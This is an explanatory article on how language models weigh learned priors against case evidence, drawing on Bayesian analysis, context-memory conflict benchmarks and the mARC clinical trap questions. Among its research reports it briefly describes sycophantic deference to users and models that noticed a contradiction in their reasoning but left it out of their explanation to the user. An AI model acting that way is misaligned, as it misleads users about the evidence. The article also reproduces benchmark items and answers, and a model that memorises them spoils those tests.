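# Reliance of AI Systems on Learned Priors over New Evidence in Medicine, Law and Finance

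## When is relying on prior expectations a mistake?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a piece of writing will continue. Doctors, lawyers and financial analysts now use such models on individual cases, such as a patient, a legal dispute or a company's accounts. The model's answer depends on its learned prior, which is how likely training makes each answer before the model reads the case, and on the case evidence, such as a patient record, image, statute, set of facts or company report. The two usually agree. Prior override is the error in which the learned prior decides the answer even though the case evidence, properly weighed, supports a different one.

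Relying on prior expectations is a mistake in an atypical case, which resembles a familiar pattern but contains a detail that changes the right answer. One example comes from a set of test questions designed to provoke a familiar answer where that answer is wrong. A patient who takes anticoagulants, drugs that thin the blood, has become less alert. This would usually suggest bleeding inside the skull and call for a CT scan of the head, but the patient's record also lists anencephaly, a condition in which the brain fails to form before birth, and a patient without a brain cannot have a brain bleed. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) describes the blood thinner as the cue, the anencephaly as the detail that blocks the usual inference, the head scan as the trap, and obtaining more clinical information as the right response.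 *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the drowsiness may be chronic, so a doctor would want the history before treating anything.

A scan is the right decision for almost every drowsy patient on anticoagulants, and a doctor or model that lacked this association would be worse at the job. A general rule against relying on priors would therefore do harm, but it is hard to say when relying on them is a mistake.

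### What a model brings to a case

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes the first stage of training, pretraining, as predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, with no labels that mark statements as true or false. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the weights hold grammar, facts and many associations, including the one between blood thinners and bleeding. Developers then train the model further, using examples of good answers and ratings or checks of its own answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing text.

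A model's parametric knowledge is what its weights hold after training. The context is whatever arrives with the question, such as the user's words, an X-ray, a contract or a page that a search tool fetched. In ordinary use, the context affects the answer but doesn't change the weights. Either the weights or the context may be enough to produce an answer. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors (2026)* gives the example of a model that must tell how many legs an animal in a picture has. The model can recognise the animal and recall the usual number, or it can find the legs and count them. To tell which it did, we would need a picture for which the two methods give different answers, such as one of a three-legged dog.

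Much of a learned prior reflects how often things appear in training text. *Counting Clues (2025)* describes a simple program that counts how often diagnoses and clinical findings occur together in two large collections of training text, then ranks candidate diagnoses by those counts. It can match a language model on diagnosis questions. This suggests that ordinary diagnosis questions reward typical associations, though it does not prove that language models work by counting. Such a program would probably get the anencephaly case wrong, because hardly anyone has written about anencephaly and anticoagulants together. Frequency in text is also a poor guide to frequency in the clinic, because doctors write up unusual cases and leave most routine ones unpublished. A learned prior can therefore be inaccurate before any new evidence comes in.

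### How much should a piece of evidence count?

Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

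Suppose 1% of patients like this one have a dangerous disease, and a certain finding is 50 times as common among those who have it as among those who do not. The finding raises the odds from 1 to 99 up to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. The disease is still more likely absent than present, so a model that answered "probably something else" would be right. It would be wrong to rule the disease out, though, because a one-in-three chance of something dangerous is ample reason to test for it. The result also depends on the 1% being accurate. If the true rate in this ward is 10%, the same finding gives odds of 50 to 9, or about 85%, and a model that assumed 1% would greatly underestimate the probability even if it had the likelihood ratio exactly right.

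To describe people who depart from the rule, Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, worked with a more general form, which puts an exponent on each term. With the exponent on the prior odds left at 1, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^b

Here b is the weight on the evidence. At b = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and at b = 0 the evidence has no effect. At b = 0.5 the likelihood ratio of 50 shrinks to its square root, about 7.1. The odds become 7.1 to 99, so the probability is about 7% instead of the correct 34%.

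| Weight on evidence (b) | Effective likelihood ratio | Probability, from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7% |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 50 | 34% |
| 1.5 | 354 | 78% |

Under Bayes' rule, raising a 1% prior to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 99. If a system gives the evidence half its proper weight (b = 0.5), the required ratio is 99 squared, or nearly ten thousand, and few findings in medicine are that strong.

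The figure of 0.5 is for illustration, but some measured values are not far from it. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared how much a model changed its probability for a claim after seeing a piece of evidence with the change that the model's own likelihoods implied. For the models they tabulate, the actual change was 0.30 to 0.48 of the implied change, and larger models mostly came closer to 1. The researchers suspect that the wording of their evidence explains part of the shortfall. They tested small models (up to about 15 billion parameters) with only pretraining, so the results can't be assumed to apply to the systems now in hospitals.

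In other experiments, models relied too little on their priors. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, put the exponent on the model's own prior and measured how much of an initial preference survived when a tool or a user proposed an answer. In one example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of 1 and accounts for the calculator's reliability in the likelihood. On arithmetic problems, nine models gave their priors weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave up too much of what they had already worked out. The setting probably explains the difference from Imran and colleagues' results, since a ready-made answer seems to influence models more than a remark from which they must draw their own inference. Most clinical findings require such an inference.

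A model can also respond strongly to evidence and still forecast poorly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like? (2026)* reports that the model whose probabilities moved most as evidence accumulated also had the worst Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. Instructions may not fix the problem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games (2026)*, which applies Grether's form to language models, reports that every model departed from Bayes' rule even when the prompt told it to follow the rule.

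### Decisive, uncertain and unreliable evidence

Anencephaly is decisive evidence against a brain bleed. A patient with a brain bleed cannot lack a brain, so the likelihood ratio is zero, and zero times any prior is zero. This holds for any positive value of b, so even a reasoner who gave the evidence half its proper weight would get this case right. A model that orders the head scan has therefore failed to connect the anencephaly to the conclusion at all, rather than merely underweighted it. The chart could be wrong, and since infants with anencephaly seldom live long, a record that also lists anticoagulants may be more likely to be miscoded. Asking for more information is the right response to that suspicion too.

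Most evidence is informative but not conclusive, and should be combined with the prior. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the prior helps. They had five language models predict numbers in 20 scientific datasets from examples, with and without the names of the variables. Names such as "beam depth" allow a model to use what it learned in training. With five examples, the names raised the median R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) by 0.34. With a hundred examples, the gain was only 0.04, because the examples then provided most of the information the models needed.

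The researchers then compared the influence of the input names with that of the examples. One task was to predict how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. Every example used equal depth and width, so only the names could show which input was which, and the predictions followed the names. When the researchers replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names, the predictions shifted towards the examples, and in four of the five models the shift fitted Bayes' rule. The models differed greatly in how much they relied on the names. On a scale from 0, where the names have no effect, to 1, where the examples have none, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.81. When the examples did not show which input was which, Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest error, 17%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the largest, 46%. But strong reliance on the names is a disadvantage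 when the examples really do depart from the textbook. For one formula, on the strength of soil, the pooled predictions followed the names even after all five examples had contradicted them. This may not have been a mistake, since a careful engineer with five such rows might conclude that someone had mislabelled the columns.

How much a prior should resist new evidence depends on how much evidence supports it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both estimate a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. After one more head, the standard calculation, which starts from no opinion about the coin, raises the first person's estimate to 60% and the second's to about 51%. Language models track this difference poorly. Across nine models, 64 recorded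 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when presented as a sequence, and as much as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary of the counts. A model's confidence in a prior is therefore weak evidence that the prior is well supported.

Evidence should count for less when it may be wrong. Suppose the finding in the earlier example occurs in 50% of patients with the disease and 1% of those without, which gives the likelihood ratio of 50. If one chart entry in ten reads "positive" through a clerical fault, whatever the patient's condition, a positive entry turns up in 55% of patients with the disease and about 11% of the rest. The likelihood ratio falls to about 5, and the probability of disease falls from 34% to about 5%. Kawada and Kellis give a similar formula for a source that proposes an answer. If its errors fall evenly over the wrong options, the likelihood ratio in favour of its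 answer over any other is r/(1 − r) times the number of wrong options, where r is how often the source is right. On four-option questions, a source that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 12. A good reasoner ignores a source that is right 25% of the time, because its ratio is 1.

Repeated evidence should also be discounted. Three notes in a chart may all copy one radiologist's remark, and five news stories may all rest on one press release. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs (2026)* applies an exponent, b, to the evidence because multiplying the likelihood ratios of dependent observations counts the same evidence more than once. Multiplying the ratios for two copies of a finding with a ratio of 50 gives 2,500, and b = 0.5 reduces that to the correct value of 50. So a low weight on the evidence is an error only if the likelihood ratio already allows for unreliable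 and overlapping sources.

Whether an outcome is right or wrong therefore does not settle whether prior override occurred. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that one should judge an update by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes misleads and a baseless claim is sometimes correct. For example, the estimate that the patient had a 34% chance of disease was right even if the patient turns out to have it.

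### Text that binds

A governing statute determines the answer, so it should not be weighed against prior expectations as evidence is. Suppose the general rule allows six years to bring a claim, but a special statute allows two years for the claimant's type of claim. The six-year rule may appear in nearly every legal text the model trained on, but that is not even weak evidence that this claimant has six years. Li and colleagues include a parallel in their coin experiments. When a source with a known record reports the chance of heads, an ideal observer discounts the report according to the source's reliability and drops it once the tosses contradict it. When the task instructs the observer to treat the chance as exactly some number regardless of any observations, the observer gives that number infinite weight.

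Priors are still useful for questions that the text of a statute leaves uncertain, such as whether it is in force, whether it covers the facts at hand and what an ambiguous phrase means. A reader with broad legal knowledge will answer these better than one without. The text must also be the actual statute. A user's paraphrase is only evidence of what the statute says, and its weight should depend on how reliable the user is.

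### What counts as novel

People often attribute such errors to the novelty of the case, but cases can be novel in quite different ways. In the anencephaly case, the facts are all familiar and only their combination is new. Kim and colleagues call its pattern "long-tail", meaning it has a low probability in medical texts, and they kept their questions within what a medical graduate would know. More facts would not help a model here, because it already has them all and only needs to connect two of them.

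Relying on a learned prior is a mistake when the relevant facts have changed since training, as when a legislature shortens a deadline, a regulator withdraws a drug, or a company sells the division that made most of its profit. The prior was accurate when training ended, and nothing in the weights marks it as out of date, so the correction can only come from the context. I think prior override is a particular danger here for any system trained on text, because the old rule has years of commentary, none of which shows that it still applies, while the new one may have a single page.

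Some inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data, such as images from a new type of scanner or a new financial instrument. The problem then is less the prior than the likelihood ratio, because the model has no basis for judging how much more probable the input is under one hypothesis than under another. Relying on the prior can be reasonable if the answer shows the uncertainty, but it is often better for the model to defer, either by handing the case to a person or by declining to answer. Knowledge from elsewhere is a poor substitute. When Ma and colleagues attached the variable names to the wrong columns, the gain of 0.34 fell to 0.05, and names from an unrelated field made the predictions slightly worse than using no names.

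### Errors that resemble prior override

Research papers use the term "prior-override" in conflicting ways. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning (2026)* applies it to answers that follow the model's memory instead of a supplied table, which is the sense used here, whereas *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* uses it for success in overcoming the prior. Studies that give models documents contradicting their parametric knowledge call that situation "context-memory conflict".

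Overriding evidence with a prior differs from hallucinating, which OpenAI defines as producing plausible but false statements. OpenAI traces many hallucinations to facts too rare and arbitrary to predict from patterns, such as somebody's birthday. When a model overrides evidence with a prior, every statement it makes may be true. For example, anticoagulants do raise the risk of bleeding and CT does detect it, so a fact-checker could pass each sentence of an answer that recommends a useless CT scan.

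Deference to the user, which researchers call sycophancy, is close to the opposite fault, because the model gives too much weight to an unsupported assertion in the context. *BASIL (2025)* measures sycophancy as a departure from Bayes' rule, by comparing a model's probabilities when the user holds an opinion with its probabilities when an unnamed third party holds it. The two faults are hard to treat separately. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, and this pattern held even where the suggestion was correct. A buyer who chose the less sycophantic model might therefore get the one more prone to prior override.

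The best-known human error with priors is also to give them too little weight. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* explains this error, called base-rate neglect, with breast screening: 1% of the women have cancer, the mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8:99, so only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Many people, including physicians, answer 80%. Grether's experiments confirmed base-rate neglect among participants who were inexperienced or had no money at stake. Language models may be less prone to it, though the evidence is thin. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) found that two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came close to Bayes' rule when judging which of two hospital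 workers was the doctor after one of them had performed surgery. But the models almost always put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero, so by their own estimates the surgery identified the doctor and the base rate hardly mattered.

Advice to "trust the test" would therefore help a reasoner who overrides the evidence and harm one who neglects the base rate. A probability of 7% is correct for the mammogram, but for the finding with a likelihood ratio of 50, a reasoner would reach it by giving the evidence half its weight. One cannot tell from the number alone whether the reasoner weighed the evidence correctly.

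## What does a model do when its input contradicts what it learned?

In the simplest experiment on context-memory conflict, a researcher gives a model the sentence "The capital of Poland is London", asks for the capital of Poland and records whether the model answers London or Warsaw. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2021, with swapped names, forged articles and altered drug doses. Some found that models ignore the document almost half the time, and others that models follow it about 96% of the time. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers wrote the documents and what they asked the models to do with them. It also matters which answer was true, because a model can rely on a document too much or too little.

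### How the prompt and stored knowledge combine

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. A head working on the last token gives a weight to every earlier token and combines information from their lists according to those weights. A feed-forward block then processes each list separately and adds associations learned in training, so that the list for "Poland" comes to include information about Warsaw. Each head and block adds its output to the list it worked on. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process.

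In the Polish example, some heads bring in "London" from the first sentence and raise its score, while others draw on the list for "Poland" and raise the score of "Warsaw". The odds of one answer over another are e raised to the difference between their scores. Suppose stored knowledge puts Warsaw 3 points ahead and the prompt adds 4 points to London. London then leads by 1 point and is about 2.7 times as probable as Warsaw. Adding scores multiplies odds, as Bayes' rule does, but this doesn't ensure that either source is weighted according to its reliability.

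In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) examined 31 models by converting the unfinished list of numbers after each layer into provisional scores. In every model family, the scores for the learned answer and the answer in the input separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

Earlier researchers sorted the most influential heads into memory heads, which raise the score of the remembered answer, and context heads, which raise the score of the answer in the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many heads don't keep to one role. They switched off heads one at a time in a small open model, Gemma-2b. Of the four heads that most favoured memory when the false claim was a single sentence, two favoured the context when the claim was a full passage. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the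 prompt's answer by 13 percentage points with the sentence and lowered it by 17 with the passage. A head's contribution depends on what the earlier layers pass to it, so the same head can carry both memory and context. Switching off more heads doesn't always have a larger effect. With a false passage in the prompt, switching off the most useful head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 14%.

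A few heads can still have a large effect on a given kind of prompt. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to respond to requests. In the untuned models, suppressing five context heads cut the share of answers that followed a false sentence in the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points. Suppressing five memory heads raised that share by only 4 to 25 points, and suppressing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. After tuning, largely the same heads controlled the answer, but their strength had changed. The untuned models followed a false sentence 65% to 87% of the time, and the tuned ones 22% to 37%.

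### From swapped names to forged passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered Germany. Their memorization ratio is the number of original answers divided by the number of original and substituted answers together. On questions similar to those in training, the ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. It also depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in the training set. In one comparison, it was 27% for questions whose answers had appeared there and 1.5% for the rest. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*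 (2022) reports less memorization in systems that read many passages, with 2% to 15% remaining even after the researchers had altered every passage.

Swapping a name can leave a passage that makes little sense. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that models resisted such edits, then tested them on coherent passages that ChatGPT wrote to support the false answers. When every passage contradicted what the model remembered, the memorization ratio was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The same models had resisted the swapped names, so the difference came from the passages.

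The models kept their remembered answers much more often when one passage supported the answer and another contradicted it. The ratio was then 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which is only partly fair. Two equally credible passages that contradict each other cancel out, and under Bayes' rule the prior then decides the answer. That doesn't explain why ChatGPT's ratio rose from 43% to 63% with two passages on each side, or why Llama2-7B's ratio was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second. Some of the remembered answers were also wrong, so a high ratio here doesn't mean that a model was good at resisting misinformation.

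### ClashEval

If every document in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. In the 2024 benchmark *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou therefore included cases in which the document was right and the model wrong, as well as the reverse. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a page that contained the answer, and then altered that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied doses and records by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with alternatives ranging from believable to absurd, such as Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface for Bob Green.

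| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |

Only the two OpenAI models gave up a correct answer over 60% of the time, which is the paper's headline figure. All six models were far more likely to accept a wrong document than to reject a right one. They date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions could be answered with a fact from the document, without multi-step reasoning.

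Models followed the document less often when the altered value was further from the truth and when they had given their own answer a high probability. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject, so even a model that was nearly certain of its answer often followed the document instead.

Wu and colleagues also tested a simple correction. They had the model answer with and without the document, ranked each answer's probability among other answers produced under the same condition, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. It adopted errors from wrong documents about two thirds less often, but its rate of rejecting right documents roughly quadrupled, from a low base. The tradeoff was worthwhile on this benchmark, which contains far more wrong documents than most users would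 encounter. The correction could do harm where nearly all the documents are right.

### How the task changes the result

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, varied the task they gave a model while keeping the facts the same. They tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models on questions with more than one defensible answer. For each model, they found the answer it gave consistently, then prepared one passage that agreed with it, a plausible one that contradicted it and an absurd one. One question was about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A model might answer that boulders thrown up by an impact caused them, in which case the plausible alternative passage attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one to an alien dance party.

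Contradictions made little difference when the task was to copy out a sentence. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. It therefore used passages it was told to ignore and departed from passages it was told to follow. These scores measure how well the model followed the instruction, not whether its answers were true, since a plausible contradiction could well be true.

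Repeating a passage also affected the models' answers, although it added no evidence. In one task, models read passages on both sides, and the correct answer was to report the disagreement. Among the wrong answers, 23% gave only the contradicting view. When the researchers repeated the contradicting passage, the models made fewer errors overall, but the share of wrong answers giving only the contradicting view rose to 48%.

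Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies treated three different situations as one. In the first regime, the prompt contains one document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model has already committed to an answer when the document arrives, and how well the model knows the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and their makers, each paired with a one-sentence false claim. The tests of the third regime used 100 of these questions.

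| Model | Followed the false claim when it came alone | Followed it after first giving its own answer | Followed it despite an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When told instead to use only the document, all five models followed the false claim almost every time, so the wording of the instruction changed the result by 29 to 94 points. In the second regime, familiarity clearly affected most models. GPT-5.5 followed the false claim 95% of the time on obscure subjects and 71% on famous ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views.

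Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop in the second regime to the model having committed itself earlier in the conversation. But the prompt in that condition also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may account for part of the drop. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 answered 40%, so in many cases the false claim replaced a guess rather than something the model knew.

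### Why the studies disagree

The 96% figure is 100% minus the 3.7% that Xie and colleagues report for ChatGPT. Jeripity Venkata contrasts it with a figure of 47% for models that ignored the document and credits this to Longpre and colleagues, but their paper gives no such average. Its ratios run from near zero to more than half, depending on the model and the question. Although Xie's and Longpre's results do differ greatly, much of the difference seems to come from how coherent the passages were. When Pandere and colleagues expanded a false sentence into a short, convincing passage, the tuned models that had followed the sentence 22% to 37% of the time followed the passage 88% to 99% of the time. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, a coherent passage raised the rate in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

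Coherence can't be the whole explanation. Jeripity Venkata's false claims were also single sentences, yet Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed them at least 97% of the time, and nearly as often when the subject was famous. Model size is unlikely to be the reason. These models are much larger than the ones Pandere and colleagues studied, but larger models relied more on memory in tests by both Fouilhé and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues.

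Details that have no bearing on the truth can also change the result. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question, for instance as an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course", changed how often a model gave the remembered answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the rate at which one model followed the claim from 29% to 93%, but lowered it in some other model families by up to 39 points. A percentage from one of these experiments may therefore not hold for the same model with a different prompt.

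In nearly all these experiments, the document states the conflicting answer outright, but in the anencephaly case the model has to infer it from the record. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, because contradictions did little harm when a model only had to copy from the passage and more when it had to use its own knowledge or inference. So a model that readily repeats a false capital city from a document might still order the head scan in the anencephaly case.

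### Too much trust in the document

Instructing models always to follow their input would address cases where they neglect it, but can lead them to repeat errors in that input. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected 86 questions in health, economics and psychology that five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer to each question. With that document in the prompt, the models gave the wrong answer in most cases. Across these questions and two older sets, only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. The models were misled most often on psychology questions, where they also flagged conflicts least often. Gemini and the two open models often noted the contradiction in their written reasoning but left it out of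 the explanation for the user.

A language model judged whether each response mentioned the conflict, and such judges can also favor what they learned over their input. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the humans agreed with each other. In one case, an answer faithfully repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check the answer against a reference. Checking whether a response mentions a conflict is probably easier than grading answers this way, so the figure of a third is likely to be roughly right.

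Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They found that most relied more on claims in documents than on claims by users, and that post-training strengthened this preference. Most also could not reliably tell helpful information from harmful information.

How much a model should rely on a document depends on the accuracy of both. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, a document is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the document is right about 83% of the time, so the model should usually follow it. If the document is right only half the time, the model is right in 80% of such cases. Telling a model always to follow its input suits a verified statute or a fresh laboratory result, but it would be dangerous for a page that a search tool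 found on the open web. Telling it always to rely on memory would make it reject true corrections. Jeripity Venkata's experiment could not detect this problem because it included no true claims.

### Changing the balance inside the model

Some researchers have tried to adjust the balance between memory and context directly, without retraining the model. The method of Li, Chen and Tong identifies about five attention heads that push the answer in the desired direction across several kinds of conflict. It then runs the model on the prompt twice, recording those heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. The method could steer models towards either memory or context, and it outperformed earlier methods in most tests. Instructing the model in words was much less effective. In one test, a model recalled the right fact 78% of the time when the prompt contained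 no false claim, but only 0.2% of the time when it contained a false passage. Telling the model to answer from memory raised the 0.2% only to 10.5%.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes a single adjustment that can shift a model's answers towards either its input or what it learned in training. The adjustment changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. It is calculated as the difference between the average activations on prompts with and without a conflict between the two sources, and a multiple of it is added while the model answers. Using this method requires knowing which source to favour.

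A more useful adjustment would respond to the credibility of the source. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models the same false claims in two forms, one confident ("The grass is definitely purple") and one that called the claim an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident claims in 90% of its answers and the rumours in 14%. The researchers estimated a direction in the activations that separated the two forms. Adding this direction to the activations for the rumour prompts raised the share to 76%, and subtracting it from those for the confident prompts lowered the share to 6%. A stricter test exchanged only the values that the two prompts naturally produce along this direction. This reproduced 30% to 68% of the effect in three models, so the models do use something like stated authority when they answer. However,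 stated authority is easy to fake and is not evidence that a claim is true.

The direction also worked poorly outside the task that produced it. When Shih and colleagues learned a direction from questions about colours, it closed only 9% of the gap between confident and doubtful claims about what objects are made of. A direction learned from questions about materials closed 57%. In tests on countries and US states, a direction from one task separated confident and doubtful prompts almost perfectly in the other, but changing the activations along it at any single layer moved the answers by less than 4 points. A signal that researchers can read inside a model may therefore have little influence on what the model writes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports a similar problem with attention heads. Heads affected the answer on one prompt, but transferring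 their state to another prompt had no effect, pushed the answer the wrong way, or did no better than a control. The heads that control an answer about capital cities may not control one about a patient's chart or a contract.

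## Do diagnostic models notice the detail that changes the diagnosis?

In January 2026, two research groups published tests of whether language models change their answer when one detail in a written case makes the usual answer wrong. In one test, the strongest models did about as well as physicians. In the other, GPT-5 gave the original diagnosis about half the time after an edit had made it wrong. Both tests included the strongest models of 2025, so the difference in results probably comes from how the researchers built the cases.

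### How a question sets the trap

The Einstellung effect occurs when fixation on a familiar solution keeps a person or model from seeing that the present case is different. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. People learned to get 100 units from jars holding 21, 127 and 3 by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. Given jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, many used the same long method, although 23 minus 3 is enough. The habit only made extra work for them, but a similar habit in medicine can harm a patient.

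Kim and colleagues applied the idea to 100 multiple-choice questions in the format of the US medical licensing exam, a set they call the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (mARC). Like the anencephaly question, a typical one has a familiar cue, a decisive detail and a tempting wrong option. The full version of that question describes a lethargic 40-year-old on life support with an invented disorder, "Nobrain syndrome". He takes warfarin and aspirin, and his EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, lacks the rhythm seen in healthy people. The options are a CT scan, an MRI scan, a repeat EEG, more history, and plasma with vitamin K to reverse the warfarin. GPT-4o chose the plasma and vitamin K because it interpreted the lethargy and abnormal EEG as signs of a possible brain bleed.

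In other questions, applying a standard threshold leads to the wrong answer because it doesn't fit the patient. One patient has lived his whole life on a space station, where his normal blood pressure is about 90/60. He seems to be asleep, and his pressure is 75/59, critically low by Earth's standards. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the right answer was to try to wake him.

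A model can notice the detail and still get the question wrong. Another patient, a four-year-old boy, was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. After a car accident, a nurse reports a very low blood pressure from his right arm. OpenAI's o1 pointed out that he had no suitable limb for a cuff, then recommended measuring again on his forehead, which is impossible. The question is imperfect because the boy still has his right upper arm, where a cuff normally goes, and the reading may have been real. But giving fluids, the official answer, is the best of the five options whether or not the reading was real.

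### The mARC results

In the first study, five physicians averaged 66%, significantly better than each of the best models, which were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%), and o1 (48%). Several models scored near or below 20%, about what guessing would give. Kim and colleagues also asked each model every question 15 times and used agreement between the runs to measure confidence. By that measure, even the best models were overconfident.

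A year later, Shidara and colleagues, from largely the same group, tested newer reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75%, which was not significantly different from the physicians' 66%. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning did not differ significantly from the physicians' either. GPT-5.1 rejected the forehead reading that o1 had recommended.

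The researchers then looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians had missed. The physicians averaged 36% on these and 73% on the rest. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 11 of the 20, meaning it answered them correctly in at least 11 of its 15 runs. It was reliably wrong on 5 and inconsistent on 4. The top five models were reliably right on 55% to 70% of the 20, so they don't make all the mistakes that physicians make. However, the comparison favors the models because the researchers chose the questions by the physicians' errors, which guarantees the physicians a low score.

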